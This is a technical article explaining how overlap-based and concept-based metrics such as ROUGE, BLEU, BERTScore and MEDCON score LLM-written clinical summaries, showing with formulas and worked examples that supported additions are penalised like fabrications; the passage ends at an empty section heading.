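# Why automatic summarisation metrics penalise relevant added content, and how this distorts scores for clinical summaries

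## How clinical summaries are scored against a reference

Automatic summarisation metrics score a machine-written summary, usually by measuring how much its text overlaps with a person's summary of the same material. The two best known, ROUGE and BLEU, date from the early 2000s, when researchers needed a quick way to test programs that condensed news articles or translated between languages. Medical researchers later adopted them to test software that drafts clinical documents, a job now done by large language models (LLMs). But clinicians leave things out of their summaries, and when a model includes a true and useful fact that the clinician left out, the overlap shrinks much as it would if the model had invented the fact.

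### The documents and their readers

In *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues (2023) adopt an earlier definition of clinical summarisation as gathering and distilling patient information to make a clinical task easier. What belongs in a summary therefore depends on the task, which differs from document to document.

A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves, covering the test results, diagnoses and treatment from the stay and the follow-up the patient needs. To write it, clinicians search by hand through the electronic record. About 80% of that record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study from a network of five London hospitals. The summary's main reader is whoever takes over the patient's care, typically a general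 practitioner. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), a US hospital's discharge summary must give the outcome of the stay, the disposition of the case (where the patient goes next) and the provisions for follow-up. Doctors otherwise have wide discretion, so two competent doctors can write quite different summaries of the same stay.

The SOAP note records a single encounter under four headings (StatPearls, 2024). "Subjective" holds what the patient reports, "objective" holds examination findings and test results, "assessment" holds the clinician's diagnosis based on both, and "plan" holds what happens next. Other clinicians who treat the patient read the note. A model that drafts the note usually works from a transcript of the consultation. The assessment includes the problem list, which gives the patient's diagnoses in order of importance. A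 model can compile this list from the notes in the record, for clinicians who need to understand the patient's state quickly.

Radiologists describe what they see on a scan in a findings section, then condense it into a few lines of conclusion, called the impression, mainly for the doctor who ordered the scan. Much of the research on clinical summarisation concerns this task. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, 17 of which summarised radiology reports.

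### Source, reference and candidate

In an evaluation, the model summarises a source, such as the notes from a hospital stay, the transcript of a consultation or the findings of a scan. Its output is called the candidate. The metric compares the candidate with the reference, which is a human-written summary of the same case.

Researchers rarely have a reference summary written specifically for scoring. Of the 30 studies in the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, 18 took the reference from the original clinical document, two had experts write one, and only seven validated their references in any way. The reference is therefore often a summary that a busy doctor wrote for a colleague. There is normally only one, because a hospital stay produces one discharge summary.

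The comparison uses precision and recall, which are easiest to understand in terms of atomic facts (self-contained claims such as a single diagnosis, dose or result). Precision is the share of the candidate summary's facts that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that also appear in the candidate.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts in both texts}}{\text{facts in the candidate}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in both texts}}{\text{facts in the reference}}$$

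F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference holds eight facts, the candidate holds ten, and they share six. Relative to the reference, the candidate has two omissions and four additions. Precision is 6/10, recall is 6/8, and F1 is about 0.67. ROUGE and BLEU apply similar arithmetic to words and short runs of words, because counting these doesn't require interpreting the text.

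### What ROUGE and BLEU were for

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed a metric that would let developers of translation software check the effect of daily changes without waiting for human judges, who could take months. Their central idea was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. BLEU measures precision, so words that appear in none of the reference translations lower the machine translation's score. This is reasonable for translation, because the original text determines what the translation should contain and a translator should not add to it.

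Summaries are different, because the writer chooses what to keep. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, acknowledged that a text may have several good summaries and allowed for several references in the formula. Lin developed the metric for the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest backed by the US standards institute NIST, where even simple human judging on a large scale would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE began as a recall measure. The contest set approximate summary lengths, from about 10 words to about 400, so a system could not keep raising its recall by writing more, and there was less need to measure precision. Candidate clinical summaries vary in length, and many studies now report the F1 version of ROUGE, which includes precision and therefore penalises content that is not in the reference.

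ROUGE and BLEU remain standard in the clinical literature. Bednarczyk and colleagues, whose search ran to June 2024, found ROUGE in 24 of their 30 studies (80%) and BLEU in eight. Ten studies used automatic metrics and no human evaluation. ROUGE is also common outside medicine. *References Matter* (2025), a survey of recent summarisation papers at three language-technology conferences, found it in 79% of them. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers of BioASQ, a biomedical language-processing competition, still used ROUGE to score entries in that year's clinical summarisation task. They also added an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' text on qualities such as faithfulness and completeness.

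Researchers use automatic metrics mainly because they take less time and labour than human evaluation. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, point out that human evaluators need clinical training, and people with that training have little time to spare, so frequent, rapid rounds are impractical. A metric runs in seconds and gives the same summary the same score every time. Using an established metric also lets researchers compare new scores with older ones. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* justifies its use of ROUGE-1, which compares single words, partly by an earlier paper's practice with long notes. It also makes the better argument that clinical notes tend to express drugs, findings and diagnoses in exact terms, so matching words is a fair proxy for matching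 content.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a low score may mean that a text is bad or only that it differs from the reference. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports an average ROUGE-1 of 0.25, which looks very low, but in the original BLEU experiments even a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

### Differences of wording and differences of content

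A candidate summary can differ from its reference in wording or in content, and discussions of these metrics often don't distinguish between the two. If the doctor wrote "heartburn" and the model wrote "burning in the chest", only the wording differs. ROUGE and BLEU count no match between these phrases, which lowers the candidate's score. Later metrics reduce this problem. BERTScore, for example, represents each word as a context-dependent vector and compares the vectors, so words with similar meanings can match even when they are spelled differently.

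If the model wrote "burning in the chest, worse since starting ibuprofen" and the doctor's reference summary doesn't mention ibuprofen, the two summaries differ in content. Accepting synonyms won't remove that difference, because the reference contains nothing for the extra words to match. The added detail may be helpful or dangerous, depending on whether the source supports it.

In a hypothetical case, a patient spends a week in hospital with pneumonia. The doctor's discharge summary covers the infection, the antibiotics and a follow-up X-ray. The model's draft covers all three and adds one more statement, which could be any of the following.

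- A supported addition, which the source states in the same or other words: "potassium fell to 2.9 on day three and recovered with supplements", where the laboratory results and the drug chart record exactly that.
- An inferred addition, which the source does not state but from which a clinician could reasonably conclude it: "acute kidney injury, now resolved", where no note uses the term but creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, doubled and then returned to normal.
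- An unsupported addition, which the source neither states nor gives reason to infer: "takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation", where the record mentions neither the drug nor the condition.

Much of the practical difficulty is in telling inferred additions from unsupported ones. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), an LLM judge graded 103 summaries, and the researchers then read the 23 that scored below full marks for faithfulness. Most of the errors were subtle inaccuracies or inferences that the source did not support, and few were complete fabrications. A reasonable clinician might dispute some inferences of this kind and accept others.

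Supported content can also be irrelevant, so a penalty for adding it is sometimes fair. StatPearls warns that electronic records make it easy to fill notes with data that burden a busy reader. The potassium result may be one of those details, or it may be what the general practitioner most needs to know before prescribing a diuretic.

ROUGE and BLEU cannot penalise only false additions, however, because they compare the candidate summary with the reference and do not use the patient's record. Suppose a model adds that the patient takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, which the reference does not mention. The statement is a dangerous fabrication if nothing in the record supports it, but a fact the doctor forgot if the drug chart lists warfarin and an old letter mentions atrial fibrillation. The score is the same in both cases. This is true of any metric that never receives the source, however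 well it handles language.

An LLM judge that works from the reference alone has the same limit. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which also reports ROUGE and BERTScore, used a judge to split each output into up to 60 claims and label each one as supported by the clinician's reference, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. These labels are more informative than an overlap score because they separate claims that conflict with the reference from claims that are merely absent from it. But the statements about potassium, kidney injury and warfarin would all be labelled "not addressed".

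### Current guidance

Reviewers of the field have for some time advised against relying on these metrics. Bednarczyk and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics lack the context to judge relevance, and they ask researchers to define a summary's purpose and audience before having people assess the summary against both. In *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted 35 automatic language metrics across 196 studies. They found none that correlated strongly with human evaluation, though only three of the studies had calculated a correlation.

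*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on dental scans, calls BLEU and ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE that rewards words in the same order) useful high-throughput proxies for completeness and reader preference. Higher scores correlated with fewer omissions (−0.45 to −0.48, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) and, more weakly, with fewer incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). This difference is roughly what one would expect, since overlap with a reference reflects missing content more directly than errors. The study still considers expert scoring essential for judging correctness and safety. The reference also calls for caution, because *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) found that ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 track reference content with no identified support in the record more closely than content with support.

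The most specific advice comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body of health systems and technology companies. For discharge summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* puts ROUGE and BLEU in the category "Acknowledge but do not recommend", because modern systems paraphrase where older ones copied sentences, so counting shared words is not helpful. It rates BERTScore slightly higher, as an optional way to compare models. The framework does not object to any of the three metrics for penalising added content.

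That omission matters for the two methods CHAI recommends instead. The PDQI-9 is a nine-item questionnaire for human feedback on the quality of a note. DocLens is a method in which an LLM can break the texts into claims and compare them. It gives a completeness score, which is claim recall against the reference, and a conciseness score, which is claim precision against the reference. It also checks attribution, meaning whether the source supports the claims, without using a reference. Under DocLens, "burning in the chest" should match "heartburn". But the potassium statement lowers conciseness as much as the warfarin statement does, and only the attribution check distinguishes them. A hospital that follows the framework will therefore have one score that a supported addition lowers and another that it does not, with no rule for weighing the two.

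## What an added sentence does to the score

How much an added sentence changes the score depends on the metric's formula, and for a short summary anyone can work it out by hand. The addition lowers a high score a lot, but it may barely lower a low score or even raise it slightly.

### The formulas of ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE is a family of metrics. ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. With one reference, Lin's formula is

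$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

where *g* runs over the different n-grams in the reference. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a candidate from earning credit by repetition. If the reference mentions furosemide once and the candidate mentions it five times, that is one match.

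The denominator contains only the reference's n-grams, so this is a measure of recall. For precision, researchers keep the numerator and divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate. If the candidate has *c* words, the reference has *r* words and *m* words match, then ROUGE-1 precision is *m/c* and recall is *m/r*, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Each word added to the candidate raises the denominator by one, but it raises the numerator only if it matches a reference word that the candidate has not already matched.

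ROUGE-L replaces the count of matching words with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Its precision and recall are

$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}}{c} \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}}{r} \qquad F_L = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P_L R_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. At β = 1 the formula gives the ordinary F1. For the summarisation contest, Lin used a β so large that only recall counted.

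BLEU starts from precision. For each n-gram length from one to four, Papineni and colleagues count how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference, with the same limit on repeats (they call this clipping), and divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate. This gives four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄. The score is their geometric mean multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4} \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

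Without the brevity penalty, a candidate could score highly with only a few words that were likely to appear in the reference. BLEU has no separate penalty for excess length because Papineni and colleagues reasoned that precision already penalises a text longer than its reference. They designed the formula for a whole test set, pooling the counts over all its sentences, but it also works on a single short text.

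### One reference and three candidates

Suppose a hospital treats a patient for worsening heart failure with furosemide, a diuretic. The doctor's reference summary is ten words long, and three models each produce a candidate summary.

- Reference: "heart failure exacerbation treated with iv furosemide discharged home stable"
- Candidate A: "heart failure exacerbation treated with iv furosemide"
- Candidate B: the whole reference, followed by "creatinine doubled repeat renal panel in one week"
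- Candidate C: the whole reference, followed by "pacemaker implanted on day three without any complication"

The record shows that the patient's creatinine doubled and that the team wanted the kidney tests repeated, so B's additions are supported. Nobody implanted a pacemaker, so C contains a fabrication. Each addition is eight words long, and none of those words appears in the reference.

Candidate A has seven words, all of which match, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 14/17, or 0.82. Candidate B has 18 words, of which ten match, so its F1 is 20/28, or 0.71. Candidate C has the same counts as B, so its score is the same.

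| Metric | A (stops early) | B (true addition) | C (false addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Every n-gram in A also occurs in the reference, so all four BLEU precisions are 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to e^(1 − 10/7) = 0.65. B is longer than the reference, so it has no brevity penalty, but its precisions are 10/18, 9/17, 8/16 and 7/15, and their geometric mean gives a score of 0.51.

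Candidate A scores highest on BLEU and every F1 measure, but it omits the disposition that US regulations require, which covers where the patient went and in what condition. Candidate B includes the disposition and adds a warning about the kidneys, which matters to a general practitioner looking after someone on a diuretic.

F1 is symmetric in precision and recall, so it treats missing and added content as the same kind of fault and favours the candidate with the smaller share of it. A lacks 30% of the reference, while 44% of B is absent from the reference, so A scores higher. This may be reasonable when both texts should carry the same content, as in translation. In a discharge summary, an omission can leave the next doctor uninformed, whereas a supported addition takes that doctor a few seconds to read at most, though many additions would take longer.

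More references would sometimes help. If a second doctor had summarised the same stay and mentioned the creatinine, B's extra words could match that summary. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, and ROUGE can also combine several. But an addition gets credit only if another clinician happened to write it down, and a second reference is rarely available.

### When an addition raises the score

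An addition does not always lower F1. Suppose someone adds *k* words to a candidate, and *j* of them match reference words that were still unmatched. The new score is 2(*m* + *j*)/(*c* + *k* + *r*). This exceeds the old score, 2*m*/(*c* + *r*), when

$$(m + j)(c + r) > m(c + r + k)$$

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves *j*(*c* + *r*) > *mk*, or

$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{m}{c + r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

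Added words therefore raise ROUGE-1 F1 only if the share of them that are new matches is greater than half the current F1. Candidate B adds 11 words to candidate A, and three of them ("discharged home stable") match. That share is 27%, below the 41% needed to maintain A's score of 0.82, so the score falls. The same rule applies to ROUGE-2 with word pairs in place of words, and to ROUGE-L if *j* is the increase in the longest common subsequence.

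The break-even share is highest, at 50%, when a candidate is identical to its reference. Real candidates seldom come close to matching their references. In the study of discharge summaries with an average ROUGE-1 of 0.25, the break-even share would be about one word in eight, if that average is an F1. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) studied how LLM judges compare human and machine summaries, and the machine summaries' averaged similarity to the human ones stayed below 0.55. A ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.55 would put the break-even share at 27.5%. To get higher similarity scores for the experiment, the researchers had to give models the human summaries and ask them to rephrase these while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

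When F1 is low, an added sentence can raise it by matching only common words. Suppose a 100-word candidate has 37 matches with a 200-word reference, giving an F1 of 0.247. The candidate then gains the 11-word sentence "potassium fell to 2.9 on day three and recovered with supplements". About 12% of the added words must match to keep F1 from falling, so two matches are enough. A 200-word reference that never mentions potassium could easily have unmatched copies of "to", "on", "and" and "with". If two of these match, F1 rises to 0.251, and if all four match, it rises to 0.264. A fabricated sentence of the same length with the same common words would raise F1 by the same amount.

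The same 11 words would need more matches to avoid lowering the score of a better candidate. If both texts have 200 words and share 160 of them, F1 is 0.80 and the break-even share is 40%. The sentence now needs five matches, so four common words are no longer enough. Removing common words before counting, which Lin's software allows, eliminates most of the credit from such matches and increases the penalty for additions at every starting score.

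When none of the added words matches, the loss is

$$F_1 \times \frac{k}{c + r + k}$$

The number of points lost is proportional to the current score, so the same added sentence lowers a better summary's score by more. The loss also depends on text length, as the fraction shows. Clinical references range from a dozen or so words to several hundred. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) gives average lengths for six datasets, five of them made from clinical reports, notes or consultations. The last column of the table below gives the ROUGE-1 F1 of a candidate that repeats an average-length reference exactly and then adds eight unmatched words.

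| Reference text (dataset) | Average length | F1 after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Impression of a chest X-ray (Open-i) | 14 | 0.78 |
| Impression of a chest X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | 22 | 0.85 |
| Problem list from intensive care notes (ProbSum) | 23 | 0.85 |
| Impression of a CT or MRI scan (MIMIC-III) | 61 | 0.94 |
| Assessment and plan from a consultation (ACI-Bench) | 211 | 0.98 |

Van Veen and colleagues measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. These texts contain somewhat fewer words than tokens, so the true penalties are a little larger than those in the table.

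One extra sentence lowers the score by 0.22 in the shortest chest X-ray impressions and by 0.02 in an assessment and plan. A single addition therefore lowers scores most in radiology, the most studied task. In longer documents, the penalty builds up when a model adds material throughout. For example, a candidate that reproduced a 211-word assessment perfectly and then added 30% more text that matched nothing would have an F1 of 0.87.

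Once the candidate is longer than the reference, an addition raises each of BLEU's four precisions only if its share of matching n-grams is greater than the current precision. This test is stricter than ROUGE's because the added words must match at the full current rate, rather than half of it, and in runs of up to four words. When the candidate is shorter than the reference, however, extra words also reduce the brevity penalty, so a short candidate can include a little irrelevant text with almost no loss in score. Adding one meaningless word to candidate A raises its BLEU from 0.651 to 0.655, a second lowers it to 0.650, and a third lowers it to 0.639.

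### Why recall alone is not a solution

ROUGE-1 recall reverses the ranking, with A scoring 0.70 and B scoring 1.00. The formula does not include the candidate's length, so no addition can lower recall. Reporting recall would therefore avoid penalising supported additions, but it would not penalise invented ones either, and C also scores 1.00 despite its invented pacemaker.

Recall also rewards padding. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that ROUGE computed as recall may not penalise a summary for being too long, while ROUGE computed as precision favours concise summaries even if they miss relevant details. The consultations in ACI-Bench average 1,512 tokens, against 211 for the reference. If a transcript of that length contained every word of its reference, copying out the whole transcript would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.14 and an F1 of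 0.24. For the intensive care notes in ProbSum, which average 1,013 tokens against 23 for the problem list, the F1 would be at most 0.04. Penalising added words therefore has a purpose, because without precision a copied record could count as a perfect summary.

A compromise is to raise β, the weight on recall in Lin's formula. In the heart failure example, B overtakes A once β exceeds about 1.37. At β = 2, a common choice when recall matters more, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.86. C still scores the same as B. Raising or lowering β changes the penalty for all additions together, and no value of β penalises a false addition more than a true one of the same length and overlap.

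Early researchers could rely on recall because summary length was fixed. When the candidate length *c* and the reference length *r* are both fixed, precision, recall and F1 depend only on the number of matches, so they rank the candidates in the same order.

A fixed length still penalises additions. Suppose every candidate must have ten words, and a model has written "heart failure exacerbation treated with iv furosemide", which leaves three. If it adds "discharged home stable", its recall is 1.00, but if it adds "repeat renal panel", its recall is 0.70. The second addition is supported, but it takes the place of three words that match the reference. The lower score looks like an ordinary difference in what two systems selected, and readers can't tell from it that the metric has penalised a useful fact.

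LLMs have no such limit by default, but researchers often put one in the prompt. Van Veen and colleagues asked for an impression "with minimal text", a patient's question in 15 words or fewer, and a list of three to seven problems. They explain that without a stated length, the model might produce lengthy output, occasionally longer than the input. They accept that the extra detail may sometimes be preferable, but they wanted concise summaries. Such a prompt reduces the penalty by bringing the candidate closer to the reference's length. It also discourages the model from including facts the clinician left out, whether or not a reader would want them.

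### Experiments on summary length

According to *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), researchers working on news summarisation between 2000 and 2015 compared systems at a set length and reported recall. Neural networks then began to produce summaries of varying length, and a 2016 paper proposed F1 because it could penalise longer ones. Most later work on neural summarisation adopted F1 without further discussion.

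Sun and colleagues tested whether F1 does this by varying the length of the summaries that four systems produced for the test articles of the CNN/DailyMail dataset. One system copied the opening sentences of the article, one picked sentences at random, one (TextRank) picked the most central sentences, and the fourth was a neural network. As summaries got longer, ROUGE recall rose steadily, even for random sentences, and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually. No system got a higher F1 score beyond about 100 words than it had with shorter summaries, but the systems that researchers were then comparing mostly wrote fewer than 100 words, and in that range longer summaries tended to get higher F1 scores.

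The break-even rule explains the shape of this curve. Randomly chosen sentences had an F1 of about 0.25 at 43 words, so an added sentence would raise the score if more than about one in eight of its words were new matches. Any sentence from the same article is likely to meet that threshold through names and common words. The random system's F1 rose to 0.30 at 85 words, even though its method of choosing sentences had not improved. As the summary grows, fewer easily matched reference words remain, and the score starts to fall once the share of new matches in an added sentence drops below half the current F1.

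To correct for length, Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same average length, which changed some conclusions. One system that selected whole sentences produced summaries averaging 82 words and scored 0.41, while a version that compressed those sentences averaged 43 words and scored 0.36. After the correction, the compressed version scored higher, at 1.47 against 1.38. The correction still relies only on the reference, so it cannot distinguish a useful fact from padding. Sun and colleagues also considered penalising any departure from the reference's length, but rejected this because it would assume that the reference's length is ideal. That assumption would be hard to defend for a discharge summary written at the end of a shift.

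In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 metrics on summaries of news stories, how-to articles and Reddit posts. Among summaries whose sources and references were of similar length, most metrics gave longer summaries higher scores. To rule out the possibility that the longer summaries were simply better, they shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for an unrelated text. A longer summary of the wrong text can't be more informative about the right one, yet several metrics still favoured longer summaries, though more weakly. They estimated that moving a shuffled summary up by ten percentiles in length raised ROUGE-1 by 0.30 to 0.86 points out of 100, depending on the dataset, and raised BLEU by at most 0.19 points.

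ROUGE rose on the shuffled pairs, which is the clearest demonstration that it can reward irrelevant text. Mismatched pairs have very low scores, so the break-even share is tiny and a few common words are enough to offset the length of an added sentence. BERTScore fell on the same pairs, by between 0.42 and 1.12 points. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that meaning becomes diluted in longer text. They also note that longer summaries may be more acceptable in medicine if they are more complete, although none of their data was clinical.

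In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) altered reference summaries step by step. They used 50 documents from each of four collections of scientific papers, two of them biomedical. In one test, they appended up to five sentences from other documents, one at a time, and ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU fell with each addition. In another, an LLM rewrote the summaries to be longer without adding information, and ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore fell as the text grew.

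The starting scores were different, which can explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Cachola and colleagues began with text identical to the reference, where F1 is 1. An addition could raise that score only if more than half its words were new matches, which is impossible because every word in the reference is already matched. The systems that Sun and colleagues tested started at about 0.25 to 0.40. ROUGE is therefore likely to penalise additions heavily in a study with a high average score, and may penalise them lightly or reward some in a study with a very low one.

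In the test with unrelated sentences, Cachola and colleagues rightly count a falling score as success. But the scores would also have fallen if the researchers had added relevant sentences from the right document that used words missing from the reference. The test therefore shows that ROUGE and BLEU respond to added text, but not whether they respond to its irrelevance. When two LLM judges rated the same summaries for informativeness without a reference, their ratings tended to rise as the unrelated sentences accumulated.

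### Matching words by meaning

BERTScore's word vectors were meant to solve the problem of wording, and they do so fairly well. If *x* stands for the vectors of the reference and *x̂* for those of the candidate, all scaled to length 1, then

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} x_i^{\top} \hat{x}_j \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|} \sum_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} \max_{x_i \in x} x_i^{\top} \hat{x}_j$$

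For recall, the metric matches each reference word to the most similar word in the candidate and averages the similarities. For precision, it matches each candidate word to the most similar reference word and averages those similarities. F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. The metric has no equivalent of clipping, because several words in one text can match the same word in the other.

A fourth candidate, D, restates the reference in other words: "cardiac failure flare managed using intravenous lasix sent home well" (Lasix is a brand name for furosemide). Only "failure" and "home" match exactly, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.20. If identical words have a similarity of 1 and each of the eight reworded terms has a similarity of 0.9 to its counterpart, BERTScore precision, recall and F1 are all 0.92, so BERTScore removes most of the penalty for rewording.

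Now suppose that words with no real counterpart have a similarity of 0.5 to their nearest neighbour. Candidate A has a precision of 1, a recall of (7 + 3 × 0.5)/10, or 0.85, and an F1 of 0.92. Candidate B has a recall of 1, a precision of (10 + 8 × 0.5)/18, or 0.78, and an F1 of 0.88. A is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 0.11 to 0.04 because giving unmatched words half credit compresses differences of every kind. A scores higher for any similarity below 1, because the words it omits make up a smaller share of the reference (3/10) than the added words make up of B (8/18).

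Under this assumption, C ties with B again. Real similarities would vary from word to word, and would not necessarily favour the true addition. The vector for "pacemaker" could well lie closer to "heart failure" than the vectors for "renal panel" do. The fabrication would then outscore the warning about the kidneys, because its topic is closer to what the doctor wrote.

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, adapted BERTScore to medicine by giving medical terms more weight. Their version of precision is

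$$P_{\text{Med}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|} \sum_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} w_j \max_{x_i \in x} x_i^{\top} \hat{x}_j$$

with a weight of 1 for ordinary words and, in the setting that worked best, 2 for words with a medical meaning. This makes "furosemide" count for more than "with", which is sensible when the question is whether the candidate has the right drug. It does nothing for additions, since "creatinine" and "pacemaker" are both medical terms and receive the same weight.

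Ben Abacha and colleagues point out that metrics built on models such as BERT can typically encode only 512 tokens, and that 31% of the summaries in their largest collection of consultation notes were longer than this. If the software cuts off the excess, an addition near the end of a long note has no effect on the score. They avoided this by splitting long notes into overlapping segments, so the added text still counts.

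### Matching concepts and facts

Other metrics discard the ordinary words and compare only clinical content. MEDCON, a metric for clinical notes, uses software to find the medical concepts in each text and links them to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large US database that groups different names for the same thing. It keeps certain types of concept, including disorders, drugs, devices and parts of the body. If *S* is the set of concepts in the candidate and *R* is the set in the reference, then

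$$\text{MEDCON} = \frac{2\,|S \cap R|}{|S| + |R|}$$

This is the F1 formula with concepts in place of words, and the same break-even rule applies. "Lasix" and "furosemide" should now match. Suppose the software finds two concepts in the reference, heart failure and furosemide, and two in B's addition, creatinine and the kidney. Candidate A contains both of the reference's concepts and scores 1.00, since "discharged home stable" includes no disorder, drug, device or body part. Candidate B scores 4/6, or 0.67. The gap is now 0.33, three times the gap under ROUGE-1. Additions tend to be dense in clinical terms, so a metric that counts only those terms can penalise additions more heavily than one that counts every word. If the software also finds two concepts in C's addition (a pacemaker and a complication), C scores 0.67 as well.

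RadGraph F1 applies a similar idea to radiology reports and adds structure. A trained model labels the entities in a report as anatomy or as observations, and marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain. It then labels the relations between them, for example that an observation is located at a body part. The metric computes one F1 for entities and another for relations and takes the average:

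$$\text{RadGraph F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{1,\text{entities}} + F_{1,\text{relations}}\right)$$

The labels record whether a finding is present or absent, so "no effusion" does not match "effusion". A plain set of concepts would treat them as the same. Suppose a radiologist's impression reads "small left pleural effusion". This contains four entities (small, left, pleural, effusion) and three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and the effusion is located at the pleura. A candidate repeats the phrase and adds "nodule in right upper lobe", which has another four entities and three relations. The entity and relation F1 scores both fall from 1.00 to 0.67. The findings section may describe the nodule in detail, and the patient may need another scan because of it, but RadGraph F1 would be the same if the model had made the nodule up.

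A concept metric can also reward added content instead of penalising it. Ben Abacha and colleagues proposed MIST, which represents UMLS concepts as vectors and compares them by similarity. They describe it as oriented towards recall. As printed, however, the formula adds up each candidate concept's highest similarity to any reference concept, then divides the total by the number of reference concepts. Any extra concept with a positive similarity to a reference concept therefore raises the score. With the same two reference concepts as before, candidate A scores 1.0. If the two added concepts in B each have a similarity of 0.5, B scores 1.5, and so does C on the same assumption. The invented pacemaker then raises the score as much as the supported addition does.

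The most meaningful units are atomic facts, which a person or an LLM can extract from each text and compare. The reference in the heart failure example contains three: the patient had an exacerbation of heart failure, received intravenous furosemide, and went home stable. Candidate A includes two of these and nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. Candidate B includes all three and adds two about the creatinine and the repeat test, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. Candidate D, which differs from the reference only in wording, should score 1.00. Even with perfect matching by meaning, the summary that omits the discharge scores higher than the one that includes it and adds the kidney warning.

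The margin is narrow and depends on how finely the annotator divides the text. If the annotator treats "creatinine doubled, repeat renal panel in one week" as a single fact, B has four facts and its F1 rises to 0.86, ahead of A. If the annotator splits off the timing of the test as a third added fact, B's F1 drops to 0.67. Both divisions are defensible, and two LLMs with slightly different prompts might well disagree on which to use. This choice can determine whether a terse model or a thorough one scores higher.

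Fact counts differ when annotators can consult the source. Ben Abacha and colleagues had annotators with medical backgrounds extract facts from the reference and the machine's summary, compare the two lists, and consult the source where necessary. They defined factual precision as correct facts divided by the facts in the machine's summary, and factual recall as correct facts divided by the facts in the reference. They defined a hallucination as a factual error that the source could not support.

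By this definition the pacemaker is a hallucination and the creatinine result is not, so B and C now receive different scores. But the scheme has no obvious place for B's additions. Its categories are correct, incorrect, hallucinated and omitted facts, and a "correct" fact must be correct according to both the conversation and the reference. If an annotator still counts the two additions as correct, B's factual recall is 5/3, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. If the annotator leaves them out, B's precision and recall are both 1, and the additions don't affect its scores. C's factual precision is 3/5 in either case.

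## Audits of reference notes: what they leave out and what no model could know

Penalising added content is easiest to defend when the reference contains everything worth saying. Researchers have tested whether it does by checking clinicians' summaries against the source. Clinicians omit much of the source, so a model that includes the omitted material adds content that the source supports. They also write much that isn't in the source, which a model working from that source can match only by inference or luck.

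### Two questions about every fact

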